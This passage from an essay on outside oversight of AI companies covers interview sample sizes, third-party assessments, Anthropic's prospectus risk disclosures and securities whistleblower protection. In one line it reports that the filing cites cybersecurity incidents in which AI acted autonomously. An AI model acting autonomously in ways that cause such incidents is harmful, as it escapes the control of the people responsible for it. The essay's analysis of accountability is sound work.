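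Fifteen interviews would be too few for that purpose. If 10% of staff were afraid to object and METR had picked 15 people at random, it would have had about a 21% chance of interviewing none of them (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). If only 2% were afraid, perhaps because they all worked in one badly run team, the chance of missing them would be about 74%. With 250 interviews, the number Boeing's expert panel held, the chance would be less than 1%.

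OpenAI's assessors were only beginning their work at the end of 2026. Transluce's six-week assessment was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four-month one will run into 2027.

### Statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the prospectus contains a materially false statement, or is misleading because it leaves out a fact, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors who signed it can be liable too. Leaders therefore have more to lose from a false statement in a prospectus than from one in an essay.

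Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of its 335 pages describe risks. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The length is weak evidence of candour, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves against lawsuits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, both of which any AI developer could truthfully say.

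Statements about particular events are more useful. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. It had little choice, because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Investors and the public may therefore learn from a company about some incidents it would prefer not to mention.

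Outsiders can also compare what leaders tell investors with what they tell everyone else. Amodei wrote in September that the industry must slow down. By Zvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. The two statements are consistent, because Amodei had always called for a coordinated slowdown, but the prospectus makes it clearer what Anthropic will do if its competitors carry on. Zvi also found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which limits how far outsiders should rely on the trust to restrain the company's leaders.

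The main weakness of such filings is that companies write them for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A company must disclose facts that matter to a reasonable investor, and its lawyers may well decide that an unfavourable staff survey does not qualify.

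Going public gives Anthropic's employees a further protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a fraud on shareholders. An engineer who thinks Anthropic has misled investors about the safety of its models can now report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission under that law, even if the danger is too small to meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.
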